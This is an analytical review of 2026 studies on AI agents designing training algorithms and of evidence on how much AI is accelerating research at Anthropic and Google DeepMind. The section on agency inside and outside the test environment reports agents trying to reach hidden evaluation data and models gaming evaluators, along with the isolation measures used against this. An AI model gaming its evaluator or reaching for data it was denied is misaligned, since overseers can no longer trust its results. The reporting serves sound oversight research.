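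People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The transfer problem matters most for recursive improvement, because a learning method can speed up later research only if it works on the models that do the research.

### Ten training algorithms to improve

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most direct public test of whether AI can design training algorithms, gave much less favorable results. It contains ten research projects, each with its own kind of algorithm for producing or modifying a model. An agent gets four hours and one advanced chip to improve the algorithm, and can check its ideas against a quick approximate measure. The researchers then keep only the agent's code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could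 not use.

They put all ten tasks on one scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original result to perfection)

One task is to prune a language model, removing some of its parameters while doing as little damage as possible. The measure of damage is perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The original algorithm leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4 (a loss of 3.98). An agent that reached 16.2 (a loss of 2.79) cut the loss by 30% and so scored 0.37.

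Six AI systems at various settings made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 either did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 kept the learning method and changed only things like the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed the learning method itself, through the loss, the update rule, the source of supervision or the data. They scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Systems changed the learning method in 64% of submissions when given the most time to reason and in 8% when given the least. But stronger systems also made such changes more often, so the difference in scores doesn't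 prove that these changes cause better results.

Some of the best submissions succeeded by changing the task. For example, one task was to train a model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. The submissions with perfect scores instead generated many puzzles, calculated the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This was a good idea, but it works only where a program can calculate the right answer, so it isn't a general advance in reinforcement learning.

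### Why the results look so different

The quality of the starting point matters a lot, based on 29 attempts at each of four tasks in the benchmark.

| Task | Original algorithm | Best result | Attempts that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a language model (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 |
| Training an agent on puzzles (share solved) | 17% | 100% | 17 |
| Training a small model on a larger one's feedback (mathematics score) | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 |
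| Training a model on worked examples (programming score) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 |

Nearly every attempt improved the pruning algorithm, which had a lot of room for improvement. The last two tasks use methods that companies and universities have refined intensively for years, and the agents hardly improved them. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing how slow the original program was. To speed up progress at the frontier, AI would have to beat the best human-designed methods.

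The choice of scale also exaggerates the contrast. A speed-up has no obvious upper limit, while AI4AI-Bench measures progress towards a perfect score that may be unreachable. For example, no pruned language model will predict every word with certainty. The benchmark has no human scores, so 0.250 could be better or worse than a skilled researcher would achieve in four hours.

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight cooperating agents that improved on the published methods of 105 AI papers, by nearly 10% on average, in about five hours each. A 10% gain can be close to the average result on AI4AI-Bench. For example, a method whose accuracy rose from 50% to 55% would cover a tenth of the distance to perfection and score 0.19 on that benchmark's scale. Li and colleagues also selected papers with usable code and experiments that were practical to run. Their average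 covers only the papers on which the system succeeded, while Chi and colleagues count the failures too.

The tests also differ in how much feedback the AI gets and how accurate it is. In Anthropic's speed test, the model can time its program after every change, which gives it an almost exact measure of its progress. In AI4AI-Bench, the median agent on the highest setting of one group of systems ran only 16 evaluations in four hours, all on the approximate measure. By comparison, AlphaEvolve often runs thousands of evaluations.

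### Recursive gains in limited settings

The organisers of a workshop at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, wrote that recursive self-improvement is moving from thought experiments to deployed systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes more cautiously that recursive gains have appeared only in limited settings. Both can be true, because a system can run a self-improvement loop every day without the loop speeding up. The *AI4AI Survey* (2026) adds that research on the subject is so scattered that progress is hard to judge.

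The cautious conclusion fits the experiments better. Hyperagents passed a version of the test for better improvers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine probably did, but both changed only the scaffold, the code around a frozen model. A better scaffold can bring out abilities that a model already has, but eventually little will be left to bring out. The benchmarks also limit how much improvement can be measured. An agent that solves 93% of Polyglot can gain at most seven more points, so Polyglot couldn't show whether improvement was accelerating.

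A more convincing experiment would include training. An AI would design a better learning method, researchers would use it to train a successor, and the successor would compete against the original at designing the next method, over several rounds with the same computing power. Zhang and colleagues mention letting their agents rewrite the training of the underlying model, but left this for later because it takes so much computation. A small model like the speedrun's is quick to retrain but far too weak to design a training rule. Models that can do such research take far more computing power to train, so for now only a few companies could run the experiment.

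## Experiments comparing fixed search programs with agents

In AlphaEvolve and most of its imitators, a fixed program runs the search and a language model only proposes code. If Gwern is right that agents outperform tools, developers who keep this arrangement will get worse algorithms than those who let an agent run the search. Several research groups tested this in 2026. Agents usually did better, though their lead was sometimes much smaller once both methods had the same budget. The agents seldom needed access to anything outside the test environment.

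### The two designs

| Step | Fixed search | Agent-directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build on | A rule picks earlier programs, often high scorers | The agent reads whichever earlier programs it wants |
| Writing the next program | The model replies once | The agent edits, runs and repairs the code over many model calls |
| Testing ideas before scoring | None | The agent writes and runs its own tests |
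| Scoring | The evaluator scores every program | The evaluator scores what the agent submits |
| Changing direction | A rule, if anything | The agent, sometimes after a reminder |

The choice of budget can decide the winner because the two designs use resources so differently. Limiting the number of scored programs favours the agent, because the tests it runs itself aren't counted. Giving both equal time can hide a large difference in model spending. Matching tokens or model spending is fairer, but leaves out the chips that run the tests. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) illustrates how much these measures can differ, reporting that one evolutionary search uses enough tokens for five to seven times as many independent attempts.

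### NVIDIA's kernel search

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, replaced the single model call with a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's main task was to write a faster attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip. It could read earlier versions of the kernel, hardware manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source kernel, and could compile and time its code. Over seven days, it explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. In some settings there was no measurable difference.

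People wrote both of those rival kernels, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed search could have done as well. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared AVO with three fixed searches, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and K-Search, on three other attention kernels. Each method had about 11 hours per task on one H100 chip. AVO's kernels beat those of K-Search, the best of the three, by 33%, 39% and 22%.

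Chen and colleagues credit this gain to the agent, but they matched only the time, chip and evaluator. They don't state which model the fixed searches used or how many tokens each side consumed. The gain could also have come from the agent making more calls to a better model.

A supervising mechanism also helped the agent by detecting when progress had stalled and suggesting new directions. When the researchers switched it off for 24-hour runs, the best kernel on one of the same tasks took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4. This difference is larger than AVO's lead over K-Search on that task, so an unsupervised agent might have lost to the fixed search.

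### CORAL and equal spending

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares one of its agents with three fixed search programs, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, on 11 problems in mathematics and computer systems. The agent decides which earlier attempts to read, when to run tests and when to submit, and it keeps notes for later. All four methods used Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same starting programs and evaluators. The fixed searches had three hours or 100 rounds, whichever was longer, and the agent had no more time than the quickest of them.

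CORAL had the best average score over four runs on every problem, including two ties. Its lead over the best fixed search was about 15% on transaction scheduling and about 2% or less on the other ten problems. Several of those ten scores were already close to the best known answers, so there may have been little room for a bigger lead. CORAL also needed far fewer scored programs, typically 5–20 against 60–100, but this count leaves out the agent's own tests. Qu and colleagues don't report the model costs for either method.

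The gap looked much larger on an exercise from Anthropic, where the goal is to make a program run as fast as possible on a simulated chip. The original program takes 147,734 clock cycles. One CORAL agent reduced this to 1,350, while OpenEvolve reached 2,740. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) later compared both systems with EvoX and its own agent on this exercise, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and the same amount of money for each method. The table gives the fewest cycles that each method reached.

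| Spent on the model | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,248 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| $50 | 1,213 | 1,153 | 1,214 | 976 |
| $100 | 1,174 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |

CORAL needed half as many cycles as OpenEvolve in the earlier test, but here it needed only 2% fewer at $100 and slightly more at the smaller budgets. The newer model may account for part of this change. EvoX, which lets a model rewrite the search strategy but still uses a fixed program to run the loop, beat CORAL at every budget. Each figure comes from a single run.

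AgentDiscover clearly beat them all. It differs from CORAL mainly in how it handles its history. It records every attempt in a database that the agent can query, and it regularly replaces the agent with a fresh one that hasn't seen the previous agent's reasoning. On this exercise, results differed more between the two agent designs than between CORAL and a fixed search.

On five past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese site for programming competitions, the agents CORAL and AgentDiscover both outscored the fixed searches OpenEvolve and EvoX every time, again with equal spending. AgentDiscover would have come first among the original human contestants in all five contests, CORAL in three and OpenEvolve in one. These are also single runs, but the consistent results across two agents, two fixed searches and five contests are good evidence that agents can find better algorithms for the same money.

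Even a shared evaluator can give a misleading comparison if programs can game it, as they could on a signal-processing task, one of CORAL's 11 problems. AgentDiscover led the best fixed search by 0.109 points with the original evaluator, but by only 0.031 after Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected it.

### Where the advantage comes from

These systems differ from fixed searches in too many ways to show which part of agency helps. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) isolates one part, the ability to test ideas before submitting them. It compares an agent with that ability, the same agent without it, and OpenEvolve. Each method used the same evaluator and ran five times with each of three inexpensive models.

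One task was to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, with no chance to move them later. Averaged over the three models, OpenEvolve's rules used 5.8% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The agent without tests used 5.9% more, and the agent with tests used 3.9% more. Results were similar on a task about scheduling jobs on machines. The agent without tests could still choose what to build on, remember its earlier attempts and read other agents' programs, but these abilities gave it no significant advantage over OpenEvolve on either task.

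One run shows what the tests contributed. Items have sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. The usual rule puts each item in the bin with the least room that will still take it. The agent simulated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 left, where nothing fits. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L left would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that puts an item of size s in the bin with the largest value of

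U(L) − U(L − s)

Below 20, U(L) equals L, since all that space goes to waste. Above 20, U(L) is mostly around 9. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 left and another has 110. The usual rule picks the bin with 75 and leaves a useless 15. The new rule scores the first bin 9 − 15 = −6 and the second 9 − 9 = 0, so it picks the bin with 110. In the agent's first submission, this rule cut the excess from 6.6% to 5.4%.

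Testing made the agent cost 3 to 13 times as much as it did without testing, but the average was at most about $4.50 a run. At equal cost, the agent with testing beat OpenEvolve with two of the three models and roughly matched it with the third. Peng and colleagues didn't check whether the agent without testing would have caught up if it had spent the extra money on more submissions.

Running tests may not require an agent. A fixed program could ask a model to write a test, then run the test and include the output in the next request, for a set number of rounds. None of these experiments compared such a program with an agent that decides for itself what to test and when to stop, so they show a gain from testing but not how much of that gain depends on agency.

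Agents may also benefit from putting more work into each program, but a fixed search can do this too. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested this with Vesper, a system in which coding agents write the programs but a fixed rule selects the parents. On a circle-packing problem with a fixed token budget, Vesper scored higher when its agents wrote fewer programs and reasoned longer about each.

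### Fixed searches that did as well

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* has almost no search program. Karpathy gave a general coding agent a file of instructions and a few scripts for improving the code that trains a small language model, as Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026) explain in *AUTOMODEL*. The agent works in one continuous session, keeping changes that help and discarding the rest, according to *RoboPhD* (2026). In fewer than 100 trials on one H100 chip, the agent reached a loss of about 0.978 bits per byte, which is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text.

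*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on the same task with classical optimisers, which adjust numbers without using information about what those numbers represent. The optimisers could change 14 settings, such as the network's depth and its learning rates, within ranges that people had chosen. The language models could rewrite the whole training script. Each method had three runs, each with 24 hours of training time on one chip, and started from about 0.991.

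The best classical optimiser averaged 0.9768 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9770, which is a tie given how much the runs varied. A smaller open model reached 0.9814. Ferreira and colleagues excluded the time the models took to produce suggestions, so the classical methods would have compared even better on total time. But they called the model once per trial and gave it no tools, so their "agent" couldn't run its own tests. Their result is evidence against language models as optimisers, at least for adjusting settings, but it provides little evidence about agency.

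The best method was a hybrid in which a classical optimiser ran the search and a language model made the suggestion in 30% of trials. With Opus 4.6, this reached 0.9739. When Ferreira and colleagues gave a smaller model 80% of the trials, the result worsened to 0.9902, hardly better than the starting value.

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also leaves a fixed program in charge of the search. The program picks the parent, shifts gradually from exploring widely to refining the best solutions, and borrows from other lines of work when one stalls. The models plan changes, write code and draw on a memory of earlier attempts. On MLE-Bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions, MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of cases, the best result of any system at the time, in half the usual running time. This shows that a fixed search program can get the best results on long engineering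 tasks, but MLEvolve differs from its rivals in too many ways to isolate the effect of letting an agent run the search. MLEvolve also beat AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, but both systems use a fixed program to run the search.

OpenEvolve, the most common baseline in these experiments, may not be hard to beat. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies with equal budgets, in which OpenEvolve's full method came last. In each of the four areas that Gideoni and colleagues tested, at least one simple method matched or beat a purpose-built search program. An agent's lead over OpenEvolve is therefore probably larger than its lead over the best fixed search.

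| Comparison | Same model? | Same evaluator? | Kept equal | Could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVO and three fixed searches | Not stated | Yes | Hours and chip | Tokens, money |
| CORAL and three fixed searches | Yes | Yes | Starting programs and, roughly, hours | Tokens, money, private tests |
| AgentDiscover, on Anthropic's exercise and the contests | Yes | Yes | Money spent on the model | Programs scored, computing for tests |
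| AgenticEvolve with and without tests | Yes | Yes | Programs scored | Money |
| Language models and classical optimisers on *autoresearch* | Classical methods use none | Yes | Hours of training | Freedom to change the code |

None of the comparisons in the table gave an agent and a fixed search the same number of model calls. Peng and colleagues did so in another experiment, which allowed each method at most 1,000 calls to recover each of 12 equations from data. The agent with tests recovered the form of 11, sometimes with negligible extra terms, while a fixed search called LLM-SR recovered three. The agent spent about $6.50 on the model, and LLM-SR spent $111. However, each method had only one run per equation. The agent without tests recovered six equations, so testing again accounted for much of the lead.

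### Agency inside and outside the test environment

An agent that runs a search has to choose experiments and execute code, but it can do both in a closed environment, without browsing the internet, using other people's computers or deploying its own designs. In many arguments about tools and agents, people don't distinguish between letting an AI act inside such an environment and letting it act outside, although each removes different protections.

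Letting an agent choose which programs to run doesn't remove a human check on each experiment, because fixed searches already lack one. AlphaEvolve, for example, runs thousands of programs that nobody has read. With either design, people can still inspect the final algorithm and refuse to use it.

Putting an agent inside the search does remove two other protections, because the agent has a goal that lasts as long as the search and its work carries over from one session to the next. In AgentDiscover, the agent is told that the purpose of the run is to beat a target score, and its notes and tools remain for later agents. Such an agent has a reason to look for flaws in the evaluator and time to find them. In Peng and colleagues' final runs, agents tried to reach hidden data through their test scripts and submitted programs. An audit found that none had succeeded, but the researchers had relied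 on access rules rather than a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

Returning to a fixed search wouldn't remove this problem, because any program a model writes can attack the evaluator when it runs. In Vesper, where a fixed rule selects the parents, Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models exploited the evaluator more often. Developers need to isolate the evaluator in either design. AgentDiscover keeps the evaluator outside the agent's container and scores a copy of each program in another container, normally without network access.

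Letting an agent act outside its environment gives up the protection that engineers can enforce most directly, which is that the AI affects the world only through its output. The measured gains mostly didn't depend on this freedom. CORAL's main runs had no internet access, and AgentDiscover used web search on only two of its 24 problems. The clearest exception is a puzzle about packing shapes into a grid, where four CORAL agents covered 84.2% of the grid without web search and 89.4% with it, beating the previous record of 87%.

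A fixed library could replace some of what the web provides. AVO's library contained manuals and existing kernels. When Chen and colleagues removed it, AVO's kernels were 2% slower on one task and 14% slower on another. People can check such a library before the search begins, and the agent can read it without being able to contact anyone.

Closing the environment takes some care because the agent usually has to reach a model that runs elsewhere. AgentDiscover removes the agent's web tools by default and tells it not to look up answers, but its container keeps a network connection for the model, and the instruction alone doesn't prevent the agent from using that connection to look up answers. Prime Intellect's 18-model experiment was stricter and allowed outside connections only to the model's provider.

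All of these tasks suit a closed environment, since people can supply everything needed to design a kernel or a packing rule before the search starts. Research on large models may need new data or more chips halfway through. People could provide these on request, which would keep the agent in the closed environment but delay the search.

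## Records and staff reports from inside AI developers

In the experiments described so far, people picked problems whose answers a program could score. Staff at an AI company also have to choose the problems, work out why a training run crashed and decide which results to trust. Only the companies' own records can show how much faster all of this work now goes. Two sets of records from 2026 seem to conflict. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own research.

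### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was about to hinder progress.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few requests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR called its pipeline of information relatively narrow.

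The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

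METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up because it includes newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. thezvi writes that, with public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

The 1.9-fold figure would fit a rate that doubled once and then stayed level as well as one that is still climbing. The difference matters for recursive self-improvement because the growth models produce an explosion only if the rate keeps rising. METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. It says it might also be overestimating the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and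 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. In some growth models, limited computing power eventually stops extra research labour from being useful. If METR is right, that hasn't happened yet. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

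### Why outsiders can't check the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share means AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

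The public can't see most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

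Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a sensible reason to withhold the details of a discovery, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

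The attribution to AI also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. The company based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what current models had done.

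METR had a similar disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. A developer that measures its own acceleration also decides when its own safety rules apply, so there is good reason for someone else to measure it too.

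### What lines of code leave out

Anthropic had published simpler figures in June in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

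Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Clever and routine lines count equally, and a model may need more lines than an engineer would for the same job. People also ask for more code when it takes little effort to get. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done otherwise, so those four years aren't time saved.

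Code quality is harder to measure. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agreed. Passing tests is a weak substitute for their judgement. METR's *Notes* include a study of AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes.

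Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless tried to infer a research speed-up from the eightfold figure. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree.

A standard formula from economics illustrates this kind of inference:

research output = C^a × N^(1−a)

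Here C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as reading and planning, and a is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. In this model, that share stays the same however fast coding becomes, so eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^a. The table gives the result for three values of a, and again if only half of the new code is as useful as the old.

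| Share of time spent coding | If all the code is useful | If half of it is |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| One third | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| One fifth | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

One objection is that coding may not be what limits research. Suppose every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, and coding takes half of a researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase seems to rule out such a strict bottleneck, and this is the strongest part of the argument, but it holds only if the extra code needed as much thought as usual. A reader of Kwa's post replied that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. In that case, the amount of code could rise eightfold while the team's useful output hardly changed.

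### Choosing the next step in research

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 points where the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to each point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

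Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. All the models faced the same moments, so this is reasonable evidence that the newer model had better judgement. It isn't evidence that the model had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

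A footnote describes the opposite test, with 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results together give a rough idea of how far the models still had to go. If researchers choose badly in a share p of cases, a model with these scores would win overall with probability

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

This is above one half only if p is above about 68%, so the models would have been better guides only for researchers who went astray in more than two thirds of their decisions. The calculation is crude, since most decisions are probably neither strong nor detours. The judge was also a Claude model, and nobody carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked.

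Anthropic's staff agree that choosing problems is still mainly a human strength. The company argues that this may not limit progress much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at the fixing, as it showed by speeding up a small training program 52-fold. Ho's analysis of past efficiency gains partly supports this view, since he found few major discoveries. But he also found that those few accounted for much of the improvement as computing power grew, and Anthropic's figures don't show that Claude could have made them.

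### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in the October 2026 safety report for its flagship model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are being automated while people remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a report that drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of the changes. The share of changes that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

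Google DeepMind's own capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The later rate was about 30% higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

These findings are compatible with METR's. They describe a different company and use a different index, and Google DeepMind compared only about six months with what came before, while METR had a full year. A result that isn't significant after six months doesn't show that nothing changed. An increase of 30% would also match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The companies could also differ in how much they use AI or how good their models are at research.

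The comparison is evidence against using code counts to measure progress. AI wrote at least three quarters of the production code at both companies, yet the measured speed of progress nearly doubled at one, while the increase at the other could be due to chance. The 75% and 88% figures at Google DeepMind are compatible, because an agent can write most of a change and still need a person to correct it.

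Google's leaders sounded much more enthusiastic than the safety report. In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto a track of recursive self-improvement and that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

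Kavukcuoglu was speaking more than two months after the last figures on delegated changes, so things may have changed by then. AI could also contribute a lot without speeding up progress. If new ideas are getting harder to find, researchers need more help each year just to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying it. The setting may also matter, because a company has reasons to make AI's role sound large when promoting a model and small when assessing its risks. The measurements therefore deserve more weight than the remarks.

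### What staff say about their own speed

The largest estimates come from asking staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, staff using the company's best internal model gave an average estimate of about 12 times in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5.

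Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat below four. According to Infobae, METR called the October polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. The question is also ambiguous, since "four times" may refer to finished tasks, lines of code or the value of the results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define precisely what it is estimating and to let a third party question staff and managers.

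METR had criticised this kind of evidence before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risks from automated research were low. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and concluded that the results gave little information about the overall level of risk.

METR's doubts came partly from its own 2025 experiment, which showed how badly people can misjudge their speed. The mathematics website 3Blue1Brown summarizes it. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real issues in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each issue. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38–39%, but the programmers took 19% longer with AI.

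The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown doesn't show how useful AI is now. The gap between the believed and measured effects is more relevant, though its size and direction may vary. By 2026, some outside forecasts seem to have been too low. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

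Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more programmers, but could not get reliable results. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

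A newer design avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of their own working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the speed-up better than any poll, but it covers a single task with an exact score and compares two models, not work with AI and work without it. METR describes it as a pilot.

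### Whether a twelvefold gain is plausible

Unlike the staff estimates, Cotra's estimate starts with a doubling of overall progress and works back to how much faster researchers would have to work. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute one unit a year, the total was two. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, triple their earlier rate, to double the total to four. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because algorithms may have contributed more than half to begin with and AI may not account for all of the speed-up.

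Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power)

Doubling the pace with the same computing power then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough guess for today is a tenfold gain, close to the 12 that staff reported.

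This agreement makes the polls somewhat more believable, but it could easily be luck. The square root is an assumption, and attempts to measure how well labour can replace computing power gave contradictory answers. The conclusion also depends on METR's estimate of AI's share, and the main evidence for that estimate is redacted. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, which METR considers possible, the same reasoning would require much less labour. Algorithms would have to contribute 1.6 units instead of one, which takes about 2.6 times the labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

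The rise from about six to 12 in a few months would matter more than the level, if it were real. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at 15% more research productivity per point on Epoch's index, which amounts to a doubling every five points. A true doubling between two models less than five points apart would meet that threshold. Quick polls of people excited about a new model can't establish such a doubling, but randomly assigning researchers to successive models, as in METR's pilot, eventually could.

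### Assistants that act

The people METR interviewed said AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish reads the study as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This could suggest that most of the acceleration came from AI in a tool role, but AI assistants at Anthropic do much more than the tool Karnofsky described.

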